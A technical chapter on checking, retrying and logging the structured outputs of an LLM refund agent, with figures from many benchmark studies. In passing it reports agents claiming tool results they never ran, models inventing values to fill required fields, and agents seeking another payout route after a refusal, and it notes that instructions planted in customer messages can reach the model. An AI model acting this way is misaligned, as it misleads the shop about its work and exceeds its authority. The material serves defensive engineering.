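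Some rejections come from how an agent was built rather than from variation in a model's output. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had seven models build agents for business tasks, then ran the finished agents on test cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built one that reviews commercial contracts for breaches of company policy. The agent returned a list of violations and a summary but left out `compliant`, a required true-or-false member. This omission caused all 50 cases to fail in each of three trials, for a total of 150 rejections.

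Another agent, built by GPT-OSS-120B to make slides, expected attachments to have fields called `filename` and `content`. The benchmark supplied `file_name`, `file_data` and `file_type`, so all ten cases failed in all three trials. Srivastava and colleagues count this as 30 failed executions of one faulty agent, because their analysis of 287 builds treats repeated trials as more evidence about the same agent.

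An agent for customer records failed in all 150 executions, and one error showed that it had queried a table that did not exist. The researchers do not blame the missing table for every failure, because three of the executions returned only a general server error, while the other 147 returned clear database errors.

A defect may originate before the code is written. In many of these builds, one agent gathered the requirements and passed written instructions to a second agent that wrote the code. An audit of 292 builds found 29 in which the first agent had the names of the attachment fields but never passed them on. Another 25 builds failed because of the fields in their responses. In 19 of these, the first agent had never obtained the names from the simulated customer, and in the other 6, the coding agent received them and still made a mistake. Giving the coding agent the specification as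 a file would address the 29 builds in which the first agent didn't pass on the names, but not the 19 in which it never obtained them.

A lost field name doesn't always cause a rejection. Claude Opus 4.8 built a contract reviewer that looked for the document under the wrong names, so it never read the contracts. The reviewer still returned reports and scored 0.37 out of 1, while a similar build with clearer instructions scored 0.50.

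The software around a model can cause most of the recorded failures. In tests for *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset for extracting data from websites, 62% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed. The paper first attributed all 1,704 failures to the provider rejecting the schema, but 1,459 of them occurred because the test program made 16 calls at once and exceeded a limit of 20 schema compilations per minute. The other 245 were real rejections, mostly because a schema was too large or used `additionalProperties` in an unsupported way.

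Berriche and colleagues found a benchmark that cut off each reply at its first line break. Qwen3.6 began its replies with reasoning that contained a line break, so its answers came out empty. Correcting the settings raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026), 20.8% of Gemini 3 Flash replies parsed at first. Repairing the software that generated and routed outputs raised that share to 99.3% on the same 114 cases.

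The data that violates a schema may not come from a model. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) describes a tool server whose results lacked required fields and had a badly formatted date. If the shop's order tool returned such data, no change to the refund prompt would fix it.

A parsing failure also reveals little about whether the content is correct. In *EHR-Bench*, only 298 of 872 replies from MiniMax-M3 contained JSON that the parser could read, but a text search found exactly one verdict in every reply, and 611 of the verdicts were correct. Such a search is useful for finding out what went wrong, but it would be a poor way to approve refunds because it brings back the string tests that the schema replaced.

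Differences in parsing also make counts of invalid outputs hard to compare. *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark on reviewing mathematical code, extracted JSON from code fences for some systems but not for the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. A coding agent's output could therefore count as invalid when the same output from another system would have passed.

### A diagnostic procedure

The shop can now work through its 200 rejection events in this order:

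1. Set aside failures of the service. Suppose 45 events are timeouts and 15 are truncated replies. The team takes these up with the provider or raises the token limit, which leaves 140 events.

2. Count first attempts, separately for each model, prompt version and schema version. The 140 events come from 70 cases, each with one failed retry. The team compares the 70 with the number of cases that the agent handled under each version.

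3. Group the failures by code, keyword and location, and look for a group in which every case failed. Here, all 40 cases under prompt version 15 broke the pattern for `order_id`. The example in that prompt shows an order number without its hyphen, so one edit should remove the whole group.

4. Look for second faults. Of the remaining 30 cases, 20 have a `parse_error` because of a fence. With the fence removed, 8 conform and 12 have a `reason` that is too long. The other 10 cases already had a length error in the log, so the real number of long reasons is 22.

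5. Read the raw outputs in each group. The long reasons turn out to quote the customer's whole complaint. The prompt asks for a reason but does not ask the model to be brief.

6. Test a change to the schema on stored outputs, including accepted ones, and change only one rule at a time. With a limit of 700 characters and the fences removed, 19 of the 22 conform. The team also checks that no output which used to pass now fails.

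7. Test a change to the prompt on new outputs. The team runs the old and new prompts on the same cases, alternating between them so that a change in the provider's service affects both equally, and leaves the refunds unpaid. It then repeats step 4 on both sets, since a prompt that removes fences may only expose the long reasons inside them.

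## Deciding what happens after a rejection

The shop's team can spend a week finding out why outputs fail, but the orchestrator has to respond to each rejection while a customer waits. It has five options:

- Repair the text with ordinary code and run every check again.
- Retry with the same model, adding the error message to the request.
- Switch to another model.
- Hand the case to a person.
- Stop safely, which means applying no further effect, recording how far the case got and telling the customer only what is certain.

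A retry makes sense when the model has what it needs to correct its mistake. A model that left out `reason` can write one. If the agent's role may not issue refunds, no rewording will change that. The code in the rejection event tells the orchestrator which situation it faces:

| Rejection | First response | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| `parse_error`, with complete JSON in a fence | Remove the fence | Retry |
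| `parse_error`, any other | Retry with the parser's error | Hand over |
| `schema_error`, such as a missing field | Retry with the validator's error | Hand over |
| `truncated` | Retry with a higher token limit | Hand over |
| `timeout` from the model | Wait and send the same request | Switch |
| `model_refusal` | Hand over | |
| `rule_breach` of authority | Stop and alert the team | |
| `rule_breach` over an amount or an earlier refund | Hand over | |
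| `business_refusal` | Stop, and tell the agent why | Hand over |
| `check_unavailable` | Keep the output and repeat the check | Hand over |

Retrying after an agent exceeds its authority can do harm, because the model may respond to the error "role may not refund" by trying another route, such as store credit. The breach may also be the first sign of a hidden instruction.

When the orchestrator rejects an excessive amount, the model can replace it with one that is valid but still wrong. Suppose the agent requests 18,000 cents for the 1,800-cent lamp, and the orchestrator replies that the customer paid only 4,500. The model can respond by requesting 4,500, which passes every rule and overpays the customer by 2,700 cents. A person who opens the order will notice the extra zero in the original request.

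Switching models helps when the first model's provider is down or the model has a recurring formatting problem that another lacks. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests how well models produce random samples, retried whenever a reply was unusable. On its text and code tasks, two capable models had the highest retry rates, Mercury-2 (13.6% of calls) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (10.9%). The second model needs its own tests. Pydantic's *Retries*, a guide to the agent library PydanticAI, warns that a fallback model may answer differently and costs a different amount.

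A person who takes over a case needs the customer's message, the order, every rejected output, and the reason for each rejection. For planned handovers, a PydanticAI tool can raise `ApprovalRequired`. According to Pydantic, this normally ends the run with a deferred request instead of starting a retry.

### Repairs that preserve the output and repairs that guess

Removing a Markdown fence leaves the model's JSON unchanged. The repair code should do this only when the reply consists of one fence containing one complete JSON value, with nothing outside it. Choosing between two fenced objects would be a guess, and so would deleting an introduction, because the sentence before the object might be "I decided against this refund".

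Other common repairs change or add a value:

| Repair | What the model wrote | Result | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert text to a number | `"amount_cents": "18.00"` | 18 | The model meant dollars |
| Fill in a default | An escalation with no `cause` | `missing_information` | A tool had failed |
| Complete cut-off JSON | `"amount_cents": 18`, then nothing | 18 | The model was writing 1800 |
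| Replace an unlisted value | `"action": "return"` | `refund` | The customer should send the lamp back first |

The validator would accept all four results, so each repair can turn a visible failure into a wrong-but-valid output.

Brady (2026) argues in *Springdrift* that code for repairing broken JSON also grows one special case at a time and silently accepts gradual changes in the format. The system described in the paper, which runs agents over weeks or months, instead validates each structured output against a schema and sends any error back to the model. Brady reports that models handle this well but gives no measurements.

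The remedy for silent repairs is to log each one as a separate event, after the rejection that prompted it:

```json
{
  "event": "output.repaired",
  "rejection_id": "rej-000482",
  "repair": "remove_fence",
  "repair_version": 1,
  "hash_before": "93c0e1b7f24a",
  "hash_after": "5ad81f60c9e3"
}
```

Without these events, a model that began wrapping every reply in a code fence would look as if it had never failed. The team also needs them to trace what a faulty repair changed. If someone had added the conversion from text to numbers, the team could search for its name and find every refund it had altered. An output that needed two repairs gets two events, since one repair may be faulty when the other is not.

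### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose each attempt has a probability r = 0.70 of being right, w = 0.10 of being wrong but valid, and ρ = 0.20 of being invalid. The orchestrator accepts the first valid output and allows n attempts in total. If the attempts are independent, attempt k takes place only when the k − 1 attempts before it were all invalid, which has probability ρᵏ⁻¹. The probability of accepting a wrong output is therefore

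w + wρ + wρ² + … + wρⁿ⁻¹ = w(1 − ρⁿ) / (1 − ρ)

Replacing w with r in the sum gives the probability of accepting a right output, and replacing it with 1 gives the expected number of attempts. The probability that every attempt fails is ρⁿ.

| | No retries | One retry | Three retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and right | 70% | 84% | 87.36% |
| Accepted and wrong | 10% | 12% | 12.48% |
| Rejected in the end | 20% | 4% | 0.16% |
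| Expected attempts | 1 | 1.2 | 1.248 |

Three retries nearly eliminate rejections, but they require about a quarter more model calls and raise the share of cases that end in a wrong refund from 10% to about 12.5%.

More retries make the loop less likely to run out of attempts, but they don't change the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is w / (1 − ρ) = 0.10 / 0.80 = 12.5% in every column. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for a loop that keeps the first output to pass a check. Only a better model or a better check can lower this error rate.

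For the shop, three retries on 1,000 cases save the staff about 198 reviews but produce about 25 more wrong refunds, or one for every eight reviews saved. If reviewers are always right and model calls cost almost nothing, retrying saves money only when a wrong refund costs less than eight reviews.

Errors compound when a task has several steps. With three such steps and no later correction, the whole task comes out right only 0.875³ = 67% of the time, even with unlimited retries. Under Liu and colleagues' threshold, a 95% guarantee would require fewer than 1 − 0.95^(1/3) = 1.7% of the accepted results at each step to be wrong.

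### When failures have the same cause

In practice, attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the shop takes over a competitor whose order numbers have five digits, and 150 of the next 1,000 cases concern those orders. The schema's pattern rejects every correct order number in those 150 cases. Another 50 outputs fail by chance, so the first-attempt rejection rate is still 20%. Three retries fix almost all of the 50 but none of the 150. The final rejection rate is about 15%, instead of the 0.16% expected if attempts were independent, and the shop pays for 450 retries that could not have produced a correct output.

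Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes another reason why retries disappoint. A failed attempt usually stays in the model's context, the text it reads before replying, and may make the next attempt worse. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and each later one with a lower probability p₁, the chance of success within K attempts is

p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹]

Yang applied this to Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of the problems in a software benchmark on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. The formula gives 81.2% if p₁ is 11.3%, but Yang calculated p₁ from the 81.2%, so the match doesn't test the theory. The problems left after a first failure may have been the hard ones. Yang's other figures show how large that effect can be. USEagent, which started afresh each time, solved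 33.2% on one attempt and 49.5% within five. Independent attempts would have reached 86.7%.

Yang recommends clearing the context before every retry, but this would also delete the validator's error message, which the model needs. The orchestrator could instead resend the original request with a short description of the fault but not the failed output, although Yang did not test this.

A simple way to limit wasted retries is to stop when the same schema keyword fails at the same location after the model has received that error. The rule has to compare errors the model has been told about, because a code fence can keep the real fault out of the first error messages, as Verma found.

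The fault may also be in the check. In April 2026, a bug made Springdrift's safety check on outgoing messages reject everything, including one-word acknowledgements, until the operator fixed it. The shop therefore needs a limit on rejections across cases as well as within each one. Programmers call this a circuit breaker. After, say, 20 consecutive cases end in rejection, the orchestrator stops calling the model and alerts the team. Springdrift has a monitor for repeated rejections that can force a pause or call the operator. It can also tighten the safety thresholds, which would not have helped in this incident.

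### How a retry can produce an invented value

A missing field is the standard reason to retry. But if the model doesn't have the value, for example because no search can find the order number, a retry can lead it to make one up.

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how often models make things up to complete a form. The main test showed 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and a count of its replies, but not their text, and asked how people had reacted. Usman changed only the answer format:

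| Model | Free text | JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option | JSON with required fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The figures are the share of replies that invented a reaction. Haiku scored 0% in the last column because it broke the schema in all 40 trials, explaining in prose why it could not fill in the fields. An orchestrator would log those honest replies as parse errors and ask for valid JSON. Usman did not test retries, but repeated requests like this would put more pressure on the model to invent an answer.

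Version 2 of the refund schema lets the model use `escalate` instead of forcing an answer. The middle column suggests this works well for some models and hardly at all for others. A written instruction not to infer the reaction also failed for four of the six models that received it with the required fields. The shop has to test its own model on cases with no right answer, and Sonnet's results show why those cases should be refund requests. When Usman asked Sonnet to describe a customer's complaint from a call with no transcript, it refused every time.

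The error message should mention the way out:

```text
order_id is missing. Copy it from the customer's message or the search
results. If it is in neither, use "escalate" with the cause
"missing_information".
```

A boundary rule can then verify that an order number added on a retry appears in one of those places. *Retry Logic with Tenacity*, a guide for the Python structured-output library Instructor, includes a similar check that rejects any quotation not found in the source text. This kind of check catches invented values but not a real order number copied from the wrong place.

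Sometimes a model can satisfy a rule only by inventing data. In an example from Instructor's *Retry Mechanisms*, a model must extract "Product: Pen, Price: -5" under a rule that prices must exceed zero. The library prompts the model to fix the error, but the text contains no positive price. The right response is to report that the source is wrong.

### Retries and side effects

A rejected refund has no effect, but earlier steps in the same run may already have had one. Suppose the agent emails the customer that her claim is under review and then writes an invalid refund. If the orchestrator restarts the whole run, she gets the email twice. The orchestrator should repeat only the rejected step, and every tool that changes something needs an idempotency key that stays the same across attempts. A corrected refund can safely reuse its case's key because the shop stores keys only for requests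 it has accepted.

A request can take effect even if it returns an error. Pydantic warns that automatically resending a failed request to create a batch of model calls can create a second batch. The orchestrator should therefore check whether the request took effect before resending it. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failures, tested both approaches on 16 cases with naturally occurring errors. Verifying first succeeded in all 16, while retrying blindly succeeded in none. The verification had privileged access to the evaluator's key, so an ordinary system may do less well.

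The orchestrator should also not resubmit an output that has already failed. If a retry returns text with the same hash, the orchestrator can end the retries early, since the same text will fail again. It can also stop retrying after a business refusal, such as a closed account. It then marks the pending refund as failed, and a request to refund another card gets a new key.

`check_unavailable` is the exception, because the orchestrator can run the checks on the same output once the database is back, without calling the model.

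### AGNT2's failure policy

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AGNT2*, set out a complete policy for a market in which agents buy services from one another over a blockchain. The buyer's payment waits in escrow, a locked account, until the seller delivers. A program called a sidecar runs beside each seller's service and checks its replies:

1. The sidecar parses the reply and validates it against the format the seller has declared.
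2. If the reply fails, the sidecar calls the service again with the same parameters, up to two times.
3. If both retries fail, it records the status `PARSE_FAILURE` with no result and a payment of zero, and the buyer's money leaves escrow and returns to the buyer.
4. The system adds one to the seller's count of soft failures, which is separate from its count of disputes over dishonesty.
5. After three parse failures in a row, the seller's reputation suffers the same penalty as for a timeout. The seller does not lose its stake, the deposit that fraud would put at risk.

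With the probabilities used above, all three attempts fail in 0.2³ = 0.8% of requests. Three failed requests in a row would happen by chance about once in two million times, so the penalty would mostly fall on sellers with a persistent fault.

The policy's retries repeat the same parameters, apparently without an error message, so they help only if the failure was random. Ruan and Zhang require the service to be idempotent, but if a seller's service books a courier and ignores this requirement, one request could lead to three bookings.

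A reply that is valid but wrong goes through unchanged, and the seller gets paid. The buyer may open a dispute over quality, but Ruan and Zhang leave the method for deciding such disputes to future work. A seller that cannot answer a question therefore earns nothing for an invalid reply but may earn the full price for inventing a valid one.

Ruan and Zhang have not stress-tested the policy. They built a partial prototype and ran the sidecar with three agent frameworks, but they say the handling of malformed output is specified only in the design.

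### Retry limits in PydanticAI and Instructor

Most teams get their retry loop from a library. In November 2026, two widely used ones worked as follows:

| | PydanticAI | Instructor |
|---|---|---|
| Default number of retries | 1 for each tool and 1 for the final output | 0, according to its guide |
| Attempts allowed by `max_retries=2` | 3 | 3 |
| Feedback to the model | The validation errors | The validation errors and a request to fix them |
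| When the budget runs out | Raises an exception | Raises an exception that lists the failed attempts |
| Further limit | 50 model requests per run, by default | An optional token budget |

PydanticAI gives each tool its own failure budget and resets the counter when the tool succeeds, so a tool that fails every other time can fail repeatedly without using up a budget of 1. If the model invents a tool name, that name also gets a new budget. Instructor checks its token budget only after a failed attempt, so the last request can exceed it.

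PydanticAI marks a call "retried" if the model should correct it and "failed" if the model should accept the failure. The shop can use "retried" for schema errors and "failed" for business refusals. The library records the cause and number of each retry but reports the final rejection only as an exception, which the orchestrator has to catch and log.

Validation errors can also carry hostile text. An error often quotes the model's output, which may quote a customer's message. When the final output fails validation, PydanticAI puts the errors inside a labelled block and tells the model they come from the application, not from the user. It does not alter the text inside the block, so a planted instruction still reaches the model.

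Neither library's retry limit covers network failures, which other layers handle with their own limits. Pydantic gives an example with three attempts at the final output, three tries by OpenAI's client for each attempt, and two network requests for each try. One answer could take 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 requests, or 36 with a second model as a fallback. Pydantic advises letting a single layer retry network failures and limiting the others to one attempt.

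These layers also count different things. In an example from Instructor, the provider returns a rate-limit error, invalid JSON, a server error and finally valid JSON. The library counts these four network requests as two attempts, and the shop should log only the invalid JSON as a rejected output. Both libraries start a new budget with each call, so the shop has to use its own event log to enforce its limit for each case.

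## What an accepted output does and does not show

The orchestrator accepts most of the refund agent's outputs, and nobody reviews an output after the log marks it as accepted. The shop therefore needs to know what it can conclude from that mark.

### The guarantee

For refunds, acceptance supports this statement:

> If the payment tool receives a request, then at some moment before the payment that request conformed to version 2 of the schema and passed all four boundary rules, judged against the shop's records at that moment.

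The statement is true only if the validator and the rules work as intended, the payment tool acts on the same parsed object they checked, and requests can't reach the payment tool any other way. Under those conditions, it covers every request, whichever model wrote it and whatever a customer planted in the conversation. Even a customer who gained complete control of the agent could get at most one refund on each of her own orders, and no refund could exceed $500 or the amount she paid.

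The guarantee covers only the shop's records at the moment of the check. If a clerk entered the payment of 4,500 cents as 45,000, rule 4 would allow a refund of 45,000 cents. If the customer's bank reverses her original payment a minute after the check, the refund still goes out.

People often read more into an accepted output than this.

### True values

Suppose order A-1042 also included a vase for 2,000 cents, and the agent reads the vase's price instead of the lamp's. It requests 2,000 cents, which conforms to the schema and is less than the customer paid for the order. The orchestrator accepts the request, and the shop overpays by 200 cents.

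A wrong value can also enter earlier, through a valid call to a lookup tool. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested this with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. After an agent wrote its first tool call, the test program replaced one argument with a wrong value of the right form, such as Manchester for London. The agent could recover by noticing the wrong city in the result and calling the tool again. Across 1,085 pairs of runs on seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% without the replacement to 74.5% with it. The 52.4% rate is high partly because the prompt did not list the tools' parameters, which caused many calls to fail. In the pairs where the altered run had no failed calls, the error rate rose by 44.7 percentage points.

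Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, measured valid but wrong outputs in a task close to the refund agent's. Four open models turned restaurant orders into JSON objects, using a menu of seven items. Each object had to accept the order, ask for clarification or reject the order as unsafe. These are the results on 300 orders when the provider enforced the schema:

| Model | Valid | Exactly right | Accepted an order it should have stopped |
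|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

Enforcing the schema raised the share of Llama's outputs that were valid from 68.7% to 100%, but the share of orders that were exactly right rose only from 31.7% to 36.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The scoring was strict, so leaving out a default size counted as an error.

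Three of the mistakes show what boundary rules can and can't catch. Qwen3 accepted a burger with pineapple, which the menu didn't offer, and a rule that checks each extra against the menu would catch that. It also accepted cheese sauce for a customer who had asked for no dairy. A rule can catch this only if the model copied "no dairy" into the object, since otherwise the rule has nothing to compare the sauce with. When a customer wanted two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", Qwen3 ordered avocado in both. No rule on the object could catch that, because two bowls with avocado is a valid order. Li's scoring program caught it because someone had written down the right answer in advance, which a restaurant can't do.

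Larger commercial models have the same gap. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference, and it got the whole object right 46.9% of the time. The benchmark required exact matches, so "United States" counted as wrong where the reference had "American". Models also ran with reasoning turned off where possible. Both choices probably make the gap wider than it would be in a well-designed product.

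### The right choice

An agent can copy every value correctly and still take the wrong action. If the customer reports the broken lamp two years after buying it, the shop's policy may be to decline a refund. A refund of 1,800 cents would still pass validation, because none of the four rules covers the return period.

Wrongly declined claims are even easier to miss. All four rules protect the shop from paying too much, so a `decline` only has to conform to the schema. An agent that declined every claim would never break the contract, and its log would contain no rejected outputs.

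The restaurant orders show that models don't always get both the values and the choice of response right. GPT-OSS chose the right response in 98.7% of cases, so most of its errors were in the values. Gemma also made poor choices, accepting at least 117 of the 120 orders that it should have queried or rejected.

### The agent's account of its own work

Suppose the accepted refund has the reason "Customer's photo shows a cracked base". The schema checks that this text has between 1 and 500 characters. It can't show that the agent opened the photo or that a photo exists.

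Gurram found that agents reported tool results without having run any tool in 0% to 42.5% of traces, depending on the model. These are minimum figures because Gurram counted cases with simple rules. This happened mainly because, when a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, the surrounding program accepted the answer and never ran the call. An orchestrator can prevent this by rejecting any reply that contains both.

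It can also compare the reason with the trace. If no call opened a photo, a reason that cites one is false. But even if the agent did open the photo, the trace doesn't show that the photo determined the decision, because the model might have followed a hidden instruction and then added a plausible reason.

### Other channels and unfinished work

Acceptance covers only what passes through the check, and where a team places the check limits what it can cover. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare three places:

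| Place | What the check can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's program | Each parsed tool call, and which agent made it | Needs separate code for each agent library |
| Between the program and its tools | Each tool call and result | Anything that never becomes a tool call |
| On the network path to the model's provider | Requests and replies | Which of several agents made a request |

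They also distinguish a check that runs before an action from one that runs after it, which can only withhold the result. If the shop checked refunds by inspecting the payment tool's reply, it could hide the reply from the agent, but the refund would already have been paid.

Acceptance also does not mean that the task will be finished. The payment provider may decline the refund, or the agent may stop before it emails the customer. Only a contract over the whole sequence of actions can address these failures. Even a proof that an agent will stop does not show that it will complete the task. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Hu, 2026) proposes a design called Graph Harness, which runs an agent's plan as a fixed graph of steps with time limits and retry budgets. Hu proves that every step eventually reaches a final state, but the final states include "failed", "cancelled" and "skipped".

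### Six implementations of five business tasks

Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, set out to measure validity and correctness separately. They used five tasks with artificial data: extracting records, writing SQL queries, summarising reports, answering questions about company policies, and routing support requests. They implemented each task in six ways, five with Python libraries (PydanticAI, LangGraph, DSPy, CrewAI and Agno) and one with only the model provider's software development kit (SDK). There were 100 extraction cases and 50 for each other task. Every implementation ran every case three times, producing 5,400 outputs. All runs used gpt-4o-mini, which is now an old model.

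The test program validated each output again itself, whatever the library had reported, and then gave it a quality score from 0 to 1. It scored extraction by the fields that matched, for example, and SQL by running the query and comparing the result with the correct one. Outputs that scored below 0.99 got a flag. Of the 3,691 valid outputs, 1,290 (35%) had one:

| Task | Valid outputs | Flagged | Share flagged |
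|---|---|---|---|
| Policy questions | 609 | 370 | 61% |
| Extraction | 1,194 | 642 | 54% |
| Support routing | 551 | 175 | 32% |
| SQL | 600 | 94 | 16% |
| Summaries | 737 | 9 | 1% |

These flags mark possible errors, because the planned human review was unfinished. They also vary in seriousness. If invalid outputs scored zero, as the published averages suggest, then flagged policy answers averaged about 0.96 and flagged extractions about 0.84. The flagged SQL queries scored close to zero, because a query either returns the right result or doesn't. The 94 SQL flags may matter more than the 370 on policy questions.

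The 35% is a share of valid outputs. Ray instead counts valid but wrong outputs as a share of all outputs, and by that measure the flagged outputs are 24%.

The comparison of the six implementations is much less reliable:

| Implementation | Valid, main run | Valid on first call, small test | Average score of valid outputs, main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PydanticAI | 100% | 100% | 0.94 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 100% | 0.94 |
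| DSPy | 99.8% | 80% | 0.91 |
| SDK only | 38.8% | 100% | 0.95 |
| Agno | 38.8% | 80% | 0.94 |
| CrewAI | 32.8% | 60% | 0.94 |

The last column divides each implementation's average score by its validity, again assuming that invalid outputs scored zero. The small test used 25 cases per implementation. The SDK rose from 38.8% in the main run to 100% in the small test, while DSPy fell.

In the main run, the SDK's validity was exactly 33.3% on extraction, SQL and routing (100 of 300 outputs, 50 of 150 and 50 of 150). Random failures would be unlikely to produce exactly one third on all three tasks. Each case ran three times, so something may have broken two of every three runs. For example, the schema might have reached the model in only one of the three. Outputs with complicated formats would then fail in the other two, while some summaries would have the right format by luck, which would fit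 the 64% of SDK summaries that were valid. This explanation is a guess, because Shapiro and colleagues do not explain the pattern and their public repository leaves out the result files that could settle it.

Until someone explains those cells, the study gives no reason to prefer one library to another. Shapiro and colleagues attribute the differences to whole configurations rather than the libraries' features, but a fault in the test program could also have produced them. The finding about valid outputs is more reliable, because their average score was nearly the same in all six implementations.

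The small test also measured retries, which fixed none of the failures. Validity stayed at 80% for DSPy and Agno and at 60% for CrewAI, while the average number of calls rose from 1 to 1.6 for DSPy and Agno and to 2.2 for CrewAI. These averages match what would happen if each failing case used four calls and failed every time. The failures therefore probably had a fixed cause, like the five-digit order numbers that the refund schema would reject on every retry.

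A further test added content checks to PydanticAI, with 45 outputs per task in each condition. The average score rose from 0.966 to 0.973 on policy questions and from 0.920 to 0.933 on routing, and stayed at 0.867 on SQL. The average number of calls remained 1.00 throughout, so the checks apparently never sent an output back to the model. The small gains may be variation between runs. The test provides little evidence about how useful content checks are when they find something wrong.

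### Combining the reliability of steps

Most agents take several steps, and each accepted output feeds the next. Hu gives a lower bound on the probability that all the outputs are correct when every step has passed its check:

P(all correct) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

With 20 steps at p = 0.99 each, the bound is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* is a design paper and reports no experiments, so the value of p for each step has to come from another source.

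Hu describes p as the reliability of the check and puts it close to 1 for checks of form. That is right if "correct" means "well-formed", but a perfect schema check still accepts 2,000 cents for the lamp. For the bound to cover content, p has to be the probability that an accepted output is right, which depends on the model as well as the check. For example, a check might accept every right output and 5% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, p is 0.90 / 0.905 = 0.994, and the bound over 20 steps is 0.90. If the model is right half the time, p falls to 0.50 / 0.525 = 0.952, and the bound falls to 0.38.

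The product also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. A slightly lower bound needs no such assumption. The probability that at least one step is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, so

P(all correct) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

For the 20 steps, this bound is 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.80. The worst case occurs when no two errors fall in the same run, because the errors then spoil as many runs as possible. If the errors always fell together, 99% of runs would be correct. At this level of reliability, dropping the independence assumption lowers the figure by less than two percentage points. With 20 steps at 0.95, however, the product is 0.36 and the safer bound is zero.

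Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often agents' errors coincide. In their main experiment, one agent passed its work to another, and ordinary code scored both on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy. They fixed the hypotheses in advance and ran 6,000 tasks in each of three conditions. When both agents used the same model, Mistral Small 24B, the first failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. On 90.0% of the tasks where at least one agent failed, both did.

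If every step in a chain must succeed, multiplying the two agents' success rates gives an expected success rate of 38%, and the lower bound without assuming independence is 23%. Both agents succeeded on 60% of tasks, well above the product, because they often failed on the same tasks.

They have the opposite effect when the second agent is there as a backup. Suppose the shop has a second agent also decide each refund, and treats a case as safe if at least one agent is right. If each is wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1%. If they always make the same mistakes, both will be wrong on 10%, and the second agent adds nothing. In the experiment, the second agent succeeded on only 189 of the 2,366 tasks that the first had failed, or 8%.

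That may be partly because the second agent received the first one's bad work. But in another set-up, where the agents couldn't see each other's output, two copies of the same model still both failed on about 83% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Giving the second agent a different model weakened the association in every set-up, though not by much in practical terms. When the second agent used Gemma 3 12B, a model from another company, it succeeded on 13% of the tasks the first had failed. Once the models differed, whether they came from the same company made no consistent difference.

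These were small models with high failure rates, and the replacement models differed in ability as well as origin. A team using a stronger model therefore shouldn't assume the 90% figure applies. It can measure its own figure by running both agents on the same cases.

An even better test is to run complete cases from start to finish and count the correct results, because this requires no theory about how errors combine. When only partial data exist, Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate the lowest overall success rate consistent with how often each pair or trio of steps succeeds together. In one group of four agents, all four succeeded together on 53% of tasks. The lower bound calculated from data on single agents and pairs was only 25%, and adding data on trios raised it to 41%.

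They warn against filling the gaps with a fitted statistical model of the errors. In a simulation where the fitted model was wrong in a way that pairs could not reveal, a lower bound meant to hold 95% of the time held 36% of the time with 250 tasks and 1% with 2,000, because more data made the bound more precise around the wrong value.

A team that checks the success rate every day and stops when it looks good may be stopping on a lucky streak. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a test that allows for repeated checking. To show that more than 80% of cases succeed, the team starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and halves it after each failure. If the score ever reaches 20, the team can make the claim, with at most a 5% chance of doing so wrongly, however often it checked. An unbroken run of 26 successes would be enough. The result applies only to the models and the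 kind of cases tested, so a team that changes models has to start again.

### The charge of false confidence

All this supports the serious objection that form checks make bad outputs look trustworthy. Shapiro and colleagues write that a well-formed but wrong object "travels farther into the enterprise than a crash ever would". A manager who sees that 99% of outputs passed validation may well conclude that the agent is 99% accurate.

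Removing schema validation wouldn't prevent that mistake, because people misjudge free text as well. When Gurram scored 306 traces from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a search for matching words in the final answers rated 63.4% of them correct, while a program that checked the tool calls and values rated 5.6% correct.

A form check also leaves much less to examine. In an accepted refund, the version is fixed, the action is one of three words and the order number belongs to a real order. The remaining questions are whether the customer deserves a refund, the amount is right and the reason is true.

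Content checks are also easier to write for a structured output. Because Gurram's agents answered in ordinary sentences, the scoring program had to find each temperature, date and price in the text and allow for different ways of writing them. Leaving out the conversion of times alone lowered measured accuracy from 46.8% to 44.1%. If version 3 of the refund schema adds an `item_id` for the damaged item, the shop can check the amount with a short rule:

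```text
item = order.items.find(output.item_id)
if item is NONE:                           reject "item not in this order"
if output.amount_cents != item.paid_cents: reject "amount is not the item's price"
```

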